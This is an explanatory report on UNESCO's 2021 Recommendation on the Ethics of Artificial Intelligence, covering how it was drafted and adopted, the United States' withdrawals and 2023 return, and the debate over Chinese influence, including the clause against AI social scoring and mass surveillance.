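# UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation between the United States and China under Audrey Azoulay

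## How the Recommendation was adopted without the United States

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding text on how governments should use and regulate AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science, culture and communication, adopted it in November 2021. It sets out values and principles, such as human dignity and transparency, followed by advice in eleven policy areas, including data, education, labour and health. Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister who was UNESCO's Director-General from November 2017 to November 2025, presented it as the first global standard on AI ethics.

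The United States, home of the leading AI companies, did not belong to UNESCO when the Recommendation was adopted. It returned in 2023 and will leave again on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *What to know about UNESCO* (2025). Whether the text can be a world standard when the leading AI power was not a member of the body that adopted it depends partly on what the country missed by being outside. It had no vote on the text, but it could send people to the talks, and member states took on fairly light duties.

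### Why the United States was absent

UNESCO's main decision-making body, the General Conference, meets every two years and gives each member state one vote. In 2011 it admitted Palestine as a member despite strong opposition from the Obama administration. Two American laws from the 1990s then cut off US funding. One bars money for any UN body that admits the Palestine Liberation Organization as a member. The other bars it for any UN body that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017) recounts that the administration asked Congress for the power to waive these laws and did not get it.

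The United States had been responsible for 22% of UNESCO's assessed contributions, the yearly dues that fund the regular budget, and it now withheld roughly $80 million a year. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a member state loses its vote in the General Conference once it owes more than its dues for the current and preceding years combined. The United States lost its vote in November 2013, and by October 2017 its arrears had passed $550 million.

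On 12 October 2017 the State Department notified Irina Bokova, Azoulay's predecessor, that the United States would withdraw from UNESCO. The department's spokesperson, Nauert (2017), cited mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias at UNESCO". A notice of withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so the United States left at the end of 2018. It asked to stay on as an observer, which meant it could attend selected meetings without a vote.

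The dispute had nothing to do with AI, and the United States gave notice of its withdrawal about a month before Azoulay took office. Leaving had little effect on its voting power, because it had lost its vote five years earlier. If it had stayed and kept withholding its dues, it still could not have voted on the Recommendation in 2021 unless the General Conference had made an exception.

### The drafting and the talks

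In 2021, Azoulay told journalists that the initiative dated back to 2018 (Global Issues, *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, 2021). The formal mandate came in November 2019, eleven months after the United States left UNESCO, when the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics for its next session, in 2021.

The fullest account of what followed is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia. In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts, balanced across UNESCO's regions. They produced a first version by May and revised it after a public consultation from June to August. Member states received the draft in September and had until 31 December to send written comments. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers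 replied. UNESCO's staff spent the first two months of 2021 working the comments into the text.

Government-nominated experts then negotiated the draft in two online sessions, on 26–30 April and 21–25 June 2021. Around 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The April session covered only a very small part of the draft, so the chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, led further consultations before the second session. Over twelve days spread across three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The consultations had no power to make decisions. In June the full meeting approved most of the paragraphs one by one as proposed, though a few states used their right to reopen a point.

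The working rules favoured agreement. Delegates had agreed to discuss only substantive amendments that were highly important to the country proposing them, and Al Mulla turned away late proposals, including one from Iran and several from Russia. Many delegations withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. A state that lost an argument could ask Geingos to note its position in her report. "Consensus" here therefore means only that no state held up the text, which is compatible with many recorded objections.

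Geingos listed the United States among the 49 observers, where it and the Holy See were the only non-member states. Her report to UNESCO contains no American statement or proposal. She did note an intervention by another observer, the International Association of University Professors and Lecturers, so observers could speak and be included in the record. This makes it somewhat more likely that the Americans said nothing in June, but the evidence is weak because a separate preliminary report covers the April session. Geingos also did not name the two observers that sent written comments in 2020. The observers included organisations as well as states, so these two were not necessarily the United States and the Holy See. When UNESCO called for further amendments in May 2021, it sent the invitation to member states.

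The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, though published accounts disagree about the day. The adopting clause in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the 23rd. UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence* gave 24 November, and UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gave the Thursday of that week, 25 November. The session closed on the 24th, which rules out the Thursday. Azoulay presented the Recommendation in Paris that Thursday, and UNESCO (2021) announced the presentation in a release that described the text as already adopted. Republic World's *UNESCO chief Audrey Azoulay presents first-ever global standard on ethics of AI* (2021) distinguished the two events and also dated the adoption to Tuesday the 23rd.

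### What a recommendation obliges a state to do

The General Conference can adopt conventions, which are treaties and need a two-thirds majority, or recommendations, which need only a simple majority of the members present and voting. *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a UNESCO working document from the start of the drafting, quotes the definition of a recommendation, under which the Conference formulates principles and norms and "invites" member states to take any legislative or other steps that may be required.

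Once a recommendation is adopted, member states have two procedural duties. Article IV.4 of UNESCO's constitution gives each member one year from the close of the session to submit the recommendation to its "competent authorities", the parts of the state with the power to act on it. For the AI recommendation, that year ended on 24 November 2022. Article VIII requires each member to report on the action it has taken, at times the General Conference sets. A government could meet both duties by passing the text to a ministry and later reporting that the ministry had taken no action.

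The United States had neither the submission duty nor the reporting duty in 2021. It rejoined in July 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025), after the year for submission had ended. But the reporting duty falls on every member state and has no cut-off tied to the year of adoption, so on a plain reading it has applied to the United States since its return.

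Outside groups have argued that UNESCO recommendations carry more weight than their formal duties suggest. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*, writing about recommendations on education, calls them non-binding but says that states are politically and morally obliged to implement them. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), by an advocacy group that had followed the AI talks closely, noted that many states had stressed during the negotiations that the instrument was entirely voluntary. The group still expected it to have "significant normative value" as the first authoritative AI text negotiated at the global level, and thought that it might inform rules then under discussion in the European Union and the Council of Europe. This influence does not depend on American membership, because lawmakers can borrow from a text regardless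 of who adopted it. But the members may have agreed on less than the adoption suggests. The group complained that the negotiators had left terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies undefined, and that governments could read them in ways that conflict with their human rights obligations.

Near the end of the June session, the Russian delegation proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the clause that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought the phrase was unnecessary in a non-binding document, but they accepted it, and it remains in the adopted version.

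Delegates then used the addition to argue for keeping other passages strong. The last long debate was about how firmly to describe the role of businesses. According to Geingos's report to UNESCO, delegates chose not to weaken that clause too much because the text was non-binding and the preceding clause now contained the voluntary wording. Earlier, when Russia and Iran wanted to tie a paragraph on open data to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text left each country's laws alone. The lack of legal force thus reassured states that feared obligations and gave the majority a reason to reject amendments that would have diluted the content.

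### What the consensus covered

The members agreed on much of the text, including a passage against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or presumed trustworthiness and treating them accordingly), which China also accepted. Some states still had objections, which Geingos recorded for UNESCO at their request.

Some of these objections were narrow enough that a country could hold any of them and still apply nearly all of the Recommendation. Delegates kept a sentence saying that transparency may require sharing code or datasets where someone foresees serious threats to human rights. Singapore objected that the sentence did not make clear who would receive them, and that such a general requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property and compromise cybersecurity. Japan did not want the text to rule out legal personality for AI systems,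 as it does, because it saw no international consensus. The United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the wording on privacy from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Iran's main grievance was that the text did not mention "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority. It argued that these sanctions hold back AI in the countries they affect. Most delegations considered the subject outside UNESCO's mandate. Iran got the phrase "including through multilateralism" into the preamble and had its concern noted.

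Russia's reservations went further, because they concerned ways of finding out whether states apply the text. Under the Recommendation, UNESCO is to develop a readiness assessment, which reviews how prepared a country is to put the text into practice, and a method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. Russia wanted both to be available only "upon request". It also objected that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Other delegations replied that the draft already referred to "interested Member States", so UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted it to. Russia still reserved its position. On the clause about businesses, it added that it might have difficulty implementing parts of the text. With Iran, it had also tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the meeting kept the original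 wording.

Despite this, the General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a country-by-country vote. A state's assent did not necessarily mean that it supported the whole text. Russia counts as an adopting member like any other, although it had put on record its doubts about the human rights language, the monitoring and its own ability to comply.

### The 193 and the 102

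Azoulay said in a statement carried by UN News that the Recommendation "sets the first global normative framework" and leaves states responsible for applying it at their own level. According to Global Issues, she told journalists in Paris that it was an "important victory for multilateralism" and recalled that many people had doubted whether 193 states could find common ground.

The figure of 193 was UNESCO's whole membership in 2021, down from 195 in 2017 because the United States and Israel had left. The United Nations also has 193 members, including the United States and Israel, so readers of a headline about "193 countries" can easily assume that every UN member signed up. The text passed by acclamation, so the figure does not show how each government regarded the text.

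The number of member states that worked on the wording is closer to the 102 that attended the talks, or 53% of the membership, than to the 193 credited with the adoption. The other 91 had the right to comment and attend, and their absence does not mean they objected. UNESCO's rules require only a majority of those voting, so the adoption was regular. Azoulay's phrase is accurate if "global" means that nearly every country could negotiate the text and no member blocked it. It is an overstatement if it means that 193 governments negotiated a common position. Neither number includes the United States, which was not a member but sent observers to the talks that 91 members did not attend.

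## Why the United States returned in 2023 and is leaving again

The United States had no vote on the Recommendation in 2021. By early 2023 the Biden administration was telling Congress that the country needed a seat because UNESCO was setting standards for AI and China had become its largest contributor. Concern about Chinese influence was central to the decision to rejoin that July. Two years later the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave, mainly over Palestine and UNESCO's social agenda. A White House official also complained that China had used the agency to shape global standards, but this was a marginal reason for leaving.

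### A waiver with an expiry date

American law still barred funding for UNESCO because the agency had admitted Palestine, so a lasting return depended on Congress. In February 2022 the Israeli government told the State Department that it would not oppose a return, as Axios reported, which removed one political obstacle. In April the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, asked senators for the power to waive the ban. According to UN News' *United States commits to rejoin UNESCO* (2023), he argued that members could help shape UNESCO's norms and standards, and he pointed to its work on education and AI.

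Jewish Insider's *House Appropriations bill opens door for UNESCO reentry* (2022) described the version of the waiver that a House committee approved that summer. The president would have to certify that a return would help the country "counter Chinese influence or to promote other national interests". The waiver would lapse on 30 September 2025, or sooner if the Palestinians became full members of the UN or of another UN agency. Congress enacted a waiver in December 2022 as part of a $1.7 trillion spending law. The enacted waiver had the same expiry date, according to USA Art News.

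Hürriyet Daily News' *Blinken seeks US funds for UNESCO to counter China* reported that the president had to find that the move would counter Chinese influence, but any national interest would have been enough. The State Department's formal finding of 6 May 2023, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) later quoted, repeated both alternatives without choosing between them. The law did not require officials to put China first, so when they did, they were making a political case to Congress.

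In March 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked a Senate committee for $150 million to rejoin UNESCO. "They are working on rules, norms and standards for artificial intelligence," he said, adding that China was UNESCO's largest single contributor and that the United States was "not even at the table". John Bass, an under secretary of state, argued the same month that a country serious about "digital-age competition with China" could not stay out.

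Blinken's description was out of date in one respect, because UNESCO's main AI text was already 16 months old and the United States could no longer change it. How governments would apply the Recommendation was still open, as was narrower guidance on subjects such as AI in schools. "Rules" was also too strong a word, since none of this would bind a government.

### The terms and the vote

Azoulay had been preparing for an American return since she took office. *US rejoins the UNESCO. What's China got to do with it?*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, credited her with budget reforms and brokering agreement among Israeli, Palestinian and Jordanian diplomats on sensitive resolutions. She also met Democrats and Republicans in Washington to explain the changes. UNESCO officials later said that Israel and the Palestinians had both agreed to every relevant statement over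 eight years, according to Dawn's *Trump pulls US out of UN cultural agency Unesco for second time*. UNESCO's Executive Board still had an item on "Occupied Palestine" on its agenda in May 2023.

On 8 June 2023, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Verma wrote to Azoulay proposing that the United States rejoin UNESCO the following month. He noted that debate on the Middle East was calmer and management had improved. Azoulay told the Associated Press that the decision was "the result of five years of work", and Jill Biden thanked her for that work when the American flag was raised in Paris in July (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks by the First Lady at the UNESCO Flag-Raising Ceremony*, 2023). Such praise is normal at ceremonies, and American officials gave China as their motive for returning. Azoulay's diplomacy probably mattered because it weakened the main argument against returning.

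The United States owed about $619 million, more than UNESCO's annual operating budget of $534 million. Verma promised to pay the 2023 dues and another $10 million in voluntary contributions for Holocaust education, cultural heritage in Ukraine, the safety of journalists, and science and technology education in Africa. The voluntary contributions did not include money for AI, although Blinken had mentioned AI in his testimony.

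The administration requested $150 million for 2024 to cover dues and part of the debt, and it planned similar requests until it had paid off the rest. About half of each payment would have gone to current dues, so clearing the debt would have taken roughly eight years, but the waiver had little more than two years left. UNESCO diplomats nevertheless told the Associated Press that they expected the return to last, whoever won the 2024 presidential election.

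UNESCO's members approved the proposal by 132 votes to 10 at an extraordinary session of the General Conference on 30 June 2023. *UNESCO General Conference Accepts U.S. Membership Proposal* (Blinken, 2023) described the result as a return "with full membership privileges". Members with debts that large ordinarily have no vote, so this phrase suggests the General Conference made an exception.

China, Russia, North Korea, Belarus, Iran, Eritrea, Indonesia, Nicaragua, Syria and the Palestinian delegation voted against the United States' return, according to Zhuang's *Eye on AI as US-China rivalry enters new frontier with Unesco policymaking*. The other 51 members abstained or did not vote.

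China's tone changed with the vote. Earlier in June its ambassador to UNESCO, Yang Jin, had said that China "appreciates" the efforts to bring the United States back, and that the American absence had harmed the agency's work. After the vote he objected that the United States had skipped its dues for years because of "controllable factors" such as its own laws. He said states should join UNESCO to cooperate, not to resist "the influence of a specific country", according to Wong's *China warns against 'confrontation and division' as US regains Unesco seat*.

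Yang was objecting to the stated purpose of the return, which American officials had publicized for months. China may also have wanted to protect its own position. But the vote is weak evidence that a bloc was forming over AI. The Palestinians, for example, had their own grievance over the American funding ban.

The United States formally accepted UNESCO's constitution on 10 July 2023 and became its 194th member state. "Our organization is once again moving towards universality," Azoulay said, as Matthew Lee of the Associated Press reported. Membership was indeed closer to universal, though Israel was still outside. The return did less for the Recommendation. The United States now belonged to the body that asks states to apply it, but had never voted on the text.

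### Two years as a member

The strategy for using the seat was vague from the start. On 31 October 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Blinken that the administration had rejoined without a detailed plan for countering China. When the committee had asked in April how the State Department would use membership, the department had replied that the United States needed to be "present to shape the discussion" and that it would develop a strategy if the president used the waiver. The president had since used it, but McCaul had still seen no strategy, and he asked for one by 30 November. He also had several objections to UNESCO itself, including its treatment of Israel and Russia's presence on its World Heritage Committee.

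McCaul also objected to the cost. He wrote that the State Department had told the committee it would negotiate the arrears down, then confirmed in October that the United States would have to pay the full amount, which he put at $612 million. He thought the money could be better spent, and pointed out that the government's entire Countering Chinese Influence Fund was $325 million that year.

A different objection came later from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *Trump Doesn't Have To Quit UNESCO Again Because We Never Lawfully Rejoined*, Kontorovich (2025) argued that Biden had needed fresh authorisation from Congress and had wrongly relied on the one it gave in 1946. The 2022 law only partly answers this objection, because permission to fund UNESCO may not include permission to join it. But the dispute is about American law. UNESCO admitted the United States, and the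 Trump administration treated the country as a full member when it gave notice of withdrawal.

Little is on record about what the United States did on AI at UNESCO between July 2023 and July 2025. Blinken visited the agency in 2024, but no American proposal or programme on AI stands out. Even advocates of staying had little to cite. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) listed UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in education among the benefits of membership, but named no American contribution to it. Two years is a short time to gain influence, but the administration had told Congress that AI standards were an urgent reason to return, and there was little visible follow-up.

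### The review and the notice

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day review of American membership. He asked in particular for "an analysis of any anti-Semitism or anti-Israel sentiment within the organization", according to CBS News' *Trump pulling U.S. out of UNESCO*. The order already criticized UNESCO for failing to reform, showing anti-Israel sentiment for a decade and not addressing "mounting arrears", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Yet the United States itself owed UNESCO more than a year's operating budget in 2023.

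The White House received the review's report in May. Azoulay expected a withdrawal and had meanwhile lobbied against it in meetings with Vice President Vance, Republican donors, members of Congress and Jewish organisations, Axios reported. The American Jewish Committee wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to support her and praise her work against antisemitism. Louisiana's lieutenant governor, Billy Nungesser, who wanted more World Heritage sites in his state, also wrote to Rubio. These appeals dealt with Israel and heritage, and none visibly used the AI argument that Blinken had made two years earlier.

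The United States gave notice on 22 July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce (2025) gave three reasons: UNESCO promoted "divisive social and cultural causes"; it focused too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which she called a "globalist, ideological agenda"; and its admission of Palestine contradicted American policy and had encouraged anti-Israel rhetoric. She did not mention AI or China.

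The charge about China came from an unnamed White House official who spoke to the New York Post about the review. Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Withdraws US from UN Cultural Agency Over 'Woke' Agenda* quotes the official as saying that China had "leveraged its influence over UNESCO to advance global standards" that suited Beijing. The official did not name a standard in the quoted remarks, so it is unclear whether the complaint covered AI. Randy Fine, a Republican congressman, also said that UNESCO had let China expand its influence, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump to Pull US From UNESCO* (2025).

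Diplomats at UNESCO told Dawn that a withdrawal was politically inevitable once Biden had brought the country back and promised to pay its debts. Their explanation is consistent with the near-repetition of the 2017 complaints and the lack of high-level contact between the Trump administration and UNESCO in the weeks before the decision.

### Azoulay's reply and the 8%

Azoulay said she had expected the decision but deeply regretted it, and that it contradicted "the fundamental principles of multilateralism". She said the American reasons were the same as seven years earlier, although tensions had eased and UNESCO had become "a rare forum for consensus". She answered the charge of anti-Israel bias by pointing to UNESCO's work on Holocaust education. She mentioned the AI recommendation only as one of several achievements since 2018, alongside the rebuilding of Mosul's old city, according to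 a summary of her statement by fundsforNGOs News (2025).

Much of Azoulay's reply was about money. She said that the United States now supplied 8% of UNESCO's budget, compared with as much as 40% at some other UN bodies, and that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) quoted her as saying that UNESCO was "better protected in financial terms". According to The National (2025), she did not plan layoffs but conceded that resources would "inevitably" shrink.

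The 8% can't be compared directly with the 22% that the United States used to pay, because the 22% was a share of the dues alone, while the 8% is a share of the whole budget, including voluntary money. American dues had hardly changed, from roughly $80 million a year before 2011 to an estimated $75 million in 2025. UNESCO had become less dependent on the United States mostly because other donors were giving more.

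The United States remains a full member until the end of 2026 but has already stopped using some of its rights. It did not vote in October 2025, when the Executive Board voted 55 to 2 for Khaled el-Enany, a former Egyptian antiquities minister, to succeed Azoulay, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. El-Enany has pledged to work for an American return, according to The Sun. In April, Brookings' *As the US steps out of UNESCO, China steps up* (2026) still gave 31 December 2026 as the exit date, and as of early December the withdrawal notice stands.

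### Chinese influence as a reason to join and to leave

The Biden administration reasoned that China was gaining influence over AI standards at UNESCO and that the United States could resist this only as a member. The talks on the Recommendation lend this some support, because members could propose amendments and so had a chance to change the wording even when they could not win a vote. Russia used that right to get the words "on a voluntary basis" into the text, while the United States could only observe.

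The political scientists Christina Cottiero and Stephan Haggard think that influence at UNESCO depends not only on having a seat but on money, attention and the programmes that result. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) describes China's steady use of all of these, including voluntary contributions for projects it favours. The United States came back with a large debt, a temporary waiver and no published plan. McCaul was right that the administration had not explained how membership would counter China, but his letter does not rule out that a longer, better-funded effort would have countered China.

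The White House official's complaint that China has too much influence over UNESCO's standards is harder to turn into a reason for leaving, because an American exit removes a rival and leaves China's vote and money unchanged. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the first Trump withdrawal had already resulted in China becoming the largest contributor and increasing its staff at the agency. Cottiero and Haggard likewise think that American disengagement enabled China's rise there.

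Shaheen's history is too simple, because the withdrawal alone cannot explain why China came to pay the most. The United States had stopped paying in 2011, seven years before it left, and the funding ban was probably a bigger cause. The ban also weakens the usual case for staying in 2025, because the waiver was due to lapse that September. Unless Congress renewed it, the United States would again have been a member that could not pay, with a growing debt and eventually no vote.

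A more coherent argument for leaving is that the United States could do more against Chinese influence by spending its UNESCO dues elsewhere. Those dues are $75 million a year, almost a quarter of the Countering Chinese Influence Fund as McCaul described it in 2023. If the argument is right, an administration worried about China could reasonably leave. But someone would have to show where the money would do more, and Bruce's statement included no such comparison.

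Withdrawal might also work as pressure. UNESCO reformed its management after the United States left in 1984, and Azoulay spent more than her first term working on the complaints behind the 2018 exit. UNESCO's leadership could address those grievances, but a Director-General has much less power over how much China pays or how it votes. Azoulay's efforts also secured only two years of untroubled American membership, so her successor has less reason to think further concessions would keep the United States in.

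It is unclear from China's public reactions whether it wants the United States in UNESCO. China voted against the American return in 2023, and in 2025 its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised the exit as "not what a major country should do".

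## What China agreed to and what influence it gained

In November 2021 China and UNESCO's other members adopted the Recommendation, which states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This sentence, which closes paragraph 26 on when the use of AI is justified, seemed aimed at China's own government. American officials later told Congress that China was gaining influence over AI standards at UNESCO. That claim is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of the sentence, unless endorsing it had few consequences for China.

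### Why the endorsement was news

According to Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a summary of Melissa Heikkilä's Politico article on the endorsement, China had never before signed an international organisation's principles against using AI for mass surveillance. The article also said Beijing already used social scoring. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* cited a count by the British research firm Comparitech that put 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities in China. English-language media "scoffed", according to Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021).

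Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO assistant director-general responsible for the text, did not say whether she believed China would comply. Monitaur attributed this to the Recommendation being voluntary. She called such uses of AI "invasive" but named no country. Ramos depended on governments to apply the text and had good reason not to accuse one of them in advance, so her silence is weak evidence of what she expected.

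The South China Morning Post noted that China had published its own AI ethics guidelines more than a month earlier. Rejecting UNESCO's text would have seemed inconsistent with those guidelines.

### How China could endorse the clause and keep its practices

UN News overstated the Recommendation when it wrote that it "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance. The Recommendation says that AI "should not" be used for these purposes, but states apply it voluntarily and nobody can enforce it. The same paragraph of the Recommendation is stricter about human rights, which the use of AI "must not violate or abuse". A critic could argue that mass surveillance breaks this rule too, but a government that denies violating anyone's rights will not accept the argument.

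The paragraph also does not define social scoring or mass surveillance. A government can describe a city-wide network of facial recognition cameras as crime prevention, and say that it searches for suspects rather than watching the population. Paragraph 11 gives some support to this argument because it allows limits on human rights that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and in practice each government is the first judge of its own measures. The European Union's AI Act is more exact about social scoring. It prohibits rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits when the rating leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. These conditions are still open to dispute, but officials can check a system against them.

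The clause covers only AI systems. The usual example of social scoring is China's social credit system, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* as a patchwork of regulations, lists and rating systems, and as the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring systems. If that is right, China could promise not to use AI for social scoring and change very little. In *China's social credit score*, the MERICS analyst Brussee calls the score "more bogeyman than reality". Brussee thinks China's pledge must have puzzled the many people who had heard European politicians describe a single score governing every citizen's life.

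Social credit can still do harm, and MERICS also warned that officials could stretch the word "credit" to cover almost anything and attach disproportionate punishments to it. The clause also covers mass surveillance, where the gap between China's endorsement and its conduct is much harder to explain away. Brussee argues that people should worry about more invasive surveillance practices, in China and elsewhere. Global Issues pointed out in 2021 that UNESCO's members include several countries known for using AI for mass surveillance.

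### China's part in the drafting

The sentence on social scoring was added to paragraph 26 late in the drafting. The paragraph did not contain it in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which the independent experts finished in May, or in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which governments received that September. Someone added it during the written comments, the staff's revision or the talks, but there is no record of who. China had at least one clear chance to object, because the consultations between the two negotiating sessions covered the text from paragraph 26 onwards.

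Geingos's report to UNESCO on the talks contains no reservation about the clause from any state. She named seven countries that had asked her to record a concern or preference, but the report does not mention China.

That omission proves little, since she left other states unnamed too. "A few" members wanted more references to peace, security and stability, and one of them reopened the question in June. Iran "and others" pressed for a mention of the right to development, a cause China has long supported at the United Nations. Some members objected to a phrase about harmonising AI laws across countries. China could have taken part in any of these interventions or none. It could also have been among the 48 states that sent written comments in 2020. The report shows only that China did not ask Geingos to note a disagreement.

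Both of the experts' drafts cited the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, a set of guidelines by the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, and listed living in harmony among the core values. The adopted text drops the citation and changes the value to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Delegates moved the long lists of other organisations' principles from the preamble to an annex to Geingos's report, but Zeng's principles are missing there too. Geingos traced part of the original passage on harmony to the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, so the wording should not be read as a Chinese contribution, even though harmony is a favourite theme of Chinese official language.

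One revision went in a direction that China favours. In the adopted version, users of data "must" respect international law and national sovereignty, where the September draft had "should", and states can regulate data that passes through their territory. Many other governments want the same control over data, so this is weak evidence of Chinese influence. China has no recorded success comparable to Russia's in adding "on a voluntary basis".

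### Money

Sources differ on whether China is UNESCO's largest contributor or its second-largest funder, and both descriptions can be right for different years. Cottiero and Haggard write that China was already the largest contributor to the regular budget by 2020. The United States had left by then and had not rejoined when Blinken called China the largest contributor in March 2023.

When the United States rejoined that July, China became the second-largest payer of dues. UNESCO bases its dues on the United Nations scale, which for 2025–2027 sets the American share at 22% and the Chinese share at about 20%. When the United States leaves at the end of 2026, China will again owe the most. Cottiero and Haggard say that China was also increasing its voluntary contributions, but they give no amount, so its rank among funders of the whole budget is less clear.

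UNESCO sets members' dues mainly by national income, and China's share rose as its economy grew, so its dues are poor evidence of a plan to buy influence. Paying more gives China no extra votes in the General Conference. But a large contributor can expect officials to listen to it, and UNESCO has reason to keep China content after twice losing American funding.

Donors have more control over voluntary contributions because they can earmark them. According to Cottiero and Haggard, China has used them for education projects in Africa, its own World Heritage sites, and "Silk Road" activities that complement the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. None of these purposes involves changing the Recommendation.

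### Senior posts

Xing Qu, a Chinese diplomat, was Deputy Director-General under Azoulay, the second-highest post in the agency, while UNESCO prepared the Recommendation. But Ramos, who is Mexican, and her team in the social and human sciences sector supported the drafting and the talks, and there is no public sign that Qu intervened. UNESCO's constitution also forbids staff to take instructions from governments, so an official's nationality is not enough to show influence, though informal pressure remains possible.

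On 3 April 2026, after Azoulay had left, UNESCO named Qun Chen, a Chinese professor, as Assistant Director-General for Education. The appointment came more than four years after the Recommendation was adopted, so it could not have affected the text. The post matters for UNESCO's future work because education is one of the Recommendation's policy areas and UNESCO advises ministries on AI in schools. Brookings expects China's experience of regulating technology to inform that work.

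Other countries might welcome some of this experience. In April 2025 China introduced a "minor mode" for mobile devices, with daily time limits, filters for unsuitable content and a block between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It has since moved to restrict chatbots that simulate human personalities. Brookings regards the appointment as a shift of global authority towards China, but suggests the United States could learn from China's chatbot rules.

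### AI in education

The case for Chinese influence is strongest in education, where China helped to launch UNESCO's work on AI. In May 2019, six months before the General Conference asked for the Recommendation, UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference in Beijing that produced the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education.

*UNESCO, the geopolitics of AI, and China's engagement* (Mochizuki and Vickers, 2024, in *Comparative Education*) connects what China wants from this work to domestic politics, Xi Jinping's foreign policy and rivalry with the United States. UNESCO has unusually high prestige in East Asia, where governments use its approval to legitimise their own accounts of the past and visions of the future. Mochizuki and Vickers argue that China treats the agency as an arena for competitive national "branding", especially in AI and in science and technology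 education.

A government that wants to be seen as a leader in AI gains from a UNESCO conference or partnership even if it never changes UNESCO's texts. The same motive could help explain why China endorsed the Recommendation, including the surveillance clause, since refusing would have damaged the image it was building.

Cottiero and Haggard go further and say that China can take the lead in setting standards for AI in education. They fear a clash with European priorities such as privacy, because the Chinese government is preoccupied with controlling online content. They do not name a particular standard but are more concrete about programmes, where China's earmarked money can bring Chinese companies contracts, and schools that adopt a company's products may find it hard to switch.

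UNESCO and Codemao, a Chinese platform for teaching children to code, are bringing AI into schools across Africa, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO, Chinese firm partner to accelerate AI education in Africa* (2026). Projects like this may determine which tools pupils use, and so what AI ethics means in practice in some classrooms, but they do not change the Recommendation's wording.

### China's own account

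Chinese state media portray China as supporting UNESCO and the United States as exploiting it. *Did U.S. rejoin UNESCO for cooperation or confrontation?*, a commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN, praised the Recommendation as the first global standard of its kind and said that more than 40 countries were working with UNESCO to build on it. It did not mention the clause on social scoring and surveillance. It quoted a foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, as saying that "international organizations are not parks," and accused Washington of leaving and rejoining UNESCO for "selfish political gains."

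CGTN's complaint that the United States keeps leaving and rejoining UNESCO is fair. But CGTN attributed self-interest only to the United States, and the branding that Mochizuki and Vickers describe serves China's interests too. By August 2026, China's official account of its role covered much more than UNESCO. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, presented China as "shouldering the responsibilities of a major country". Its evidence of China's strength at home included Kimi K3, a large Chinese model that anyone can download.

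### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also begun to build its own AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed on 26 July 2025 at the opening of a conference in Shanghai, as reported in Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). The United States had given notice four days earlier that it would leave UNESCO, but the conference is annual and the timing may be a coincidence. The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

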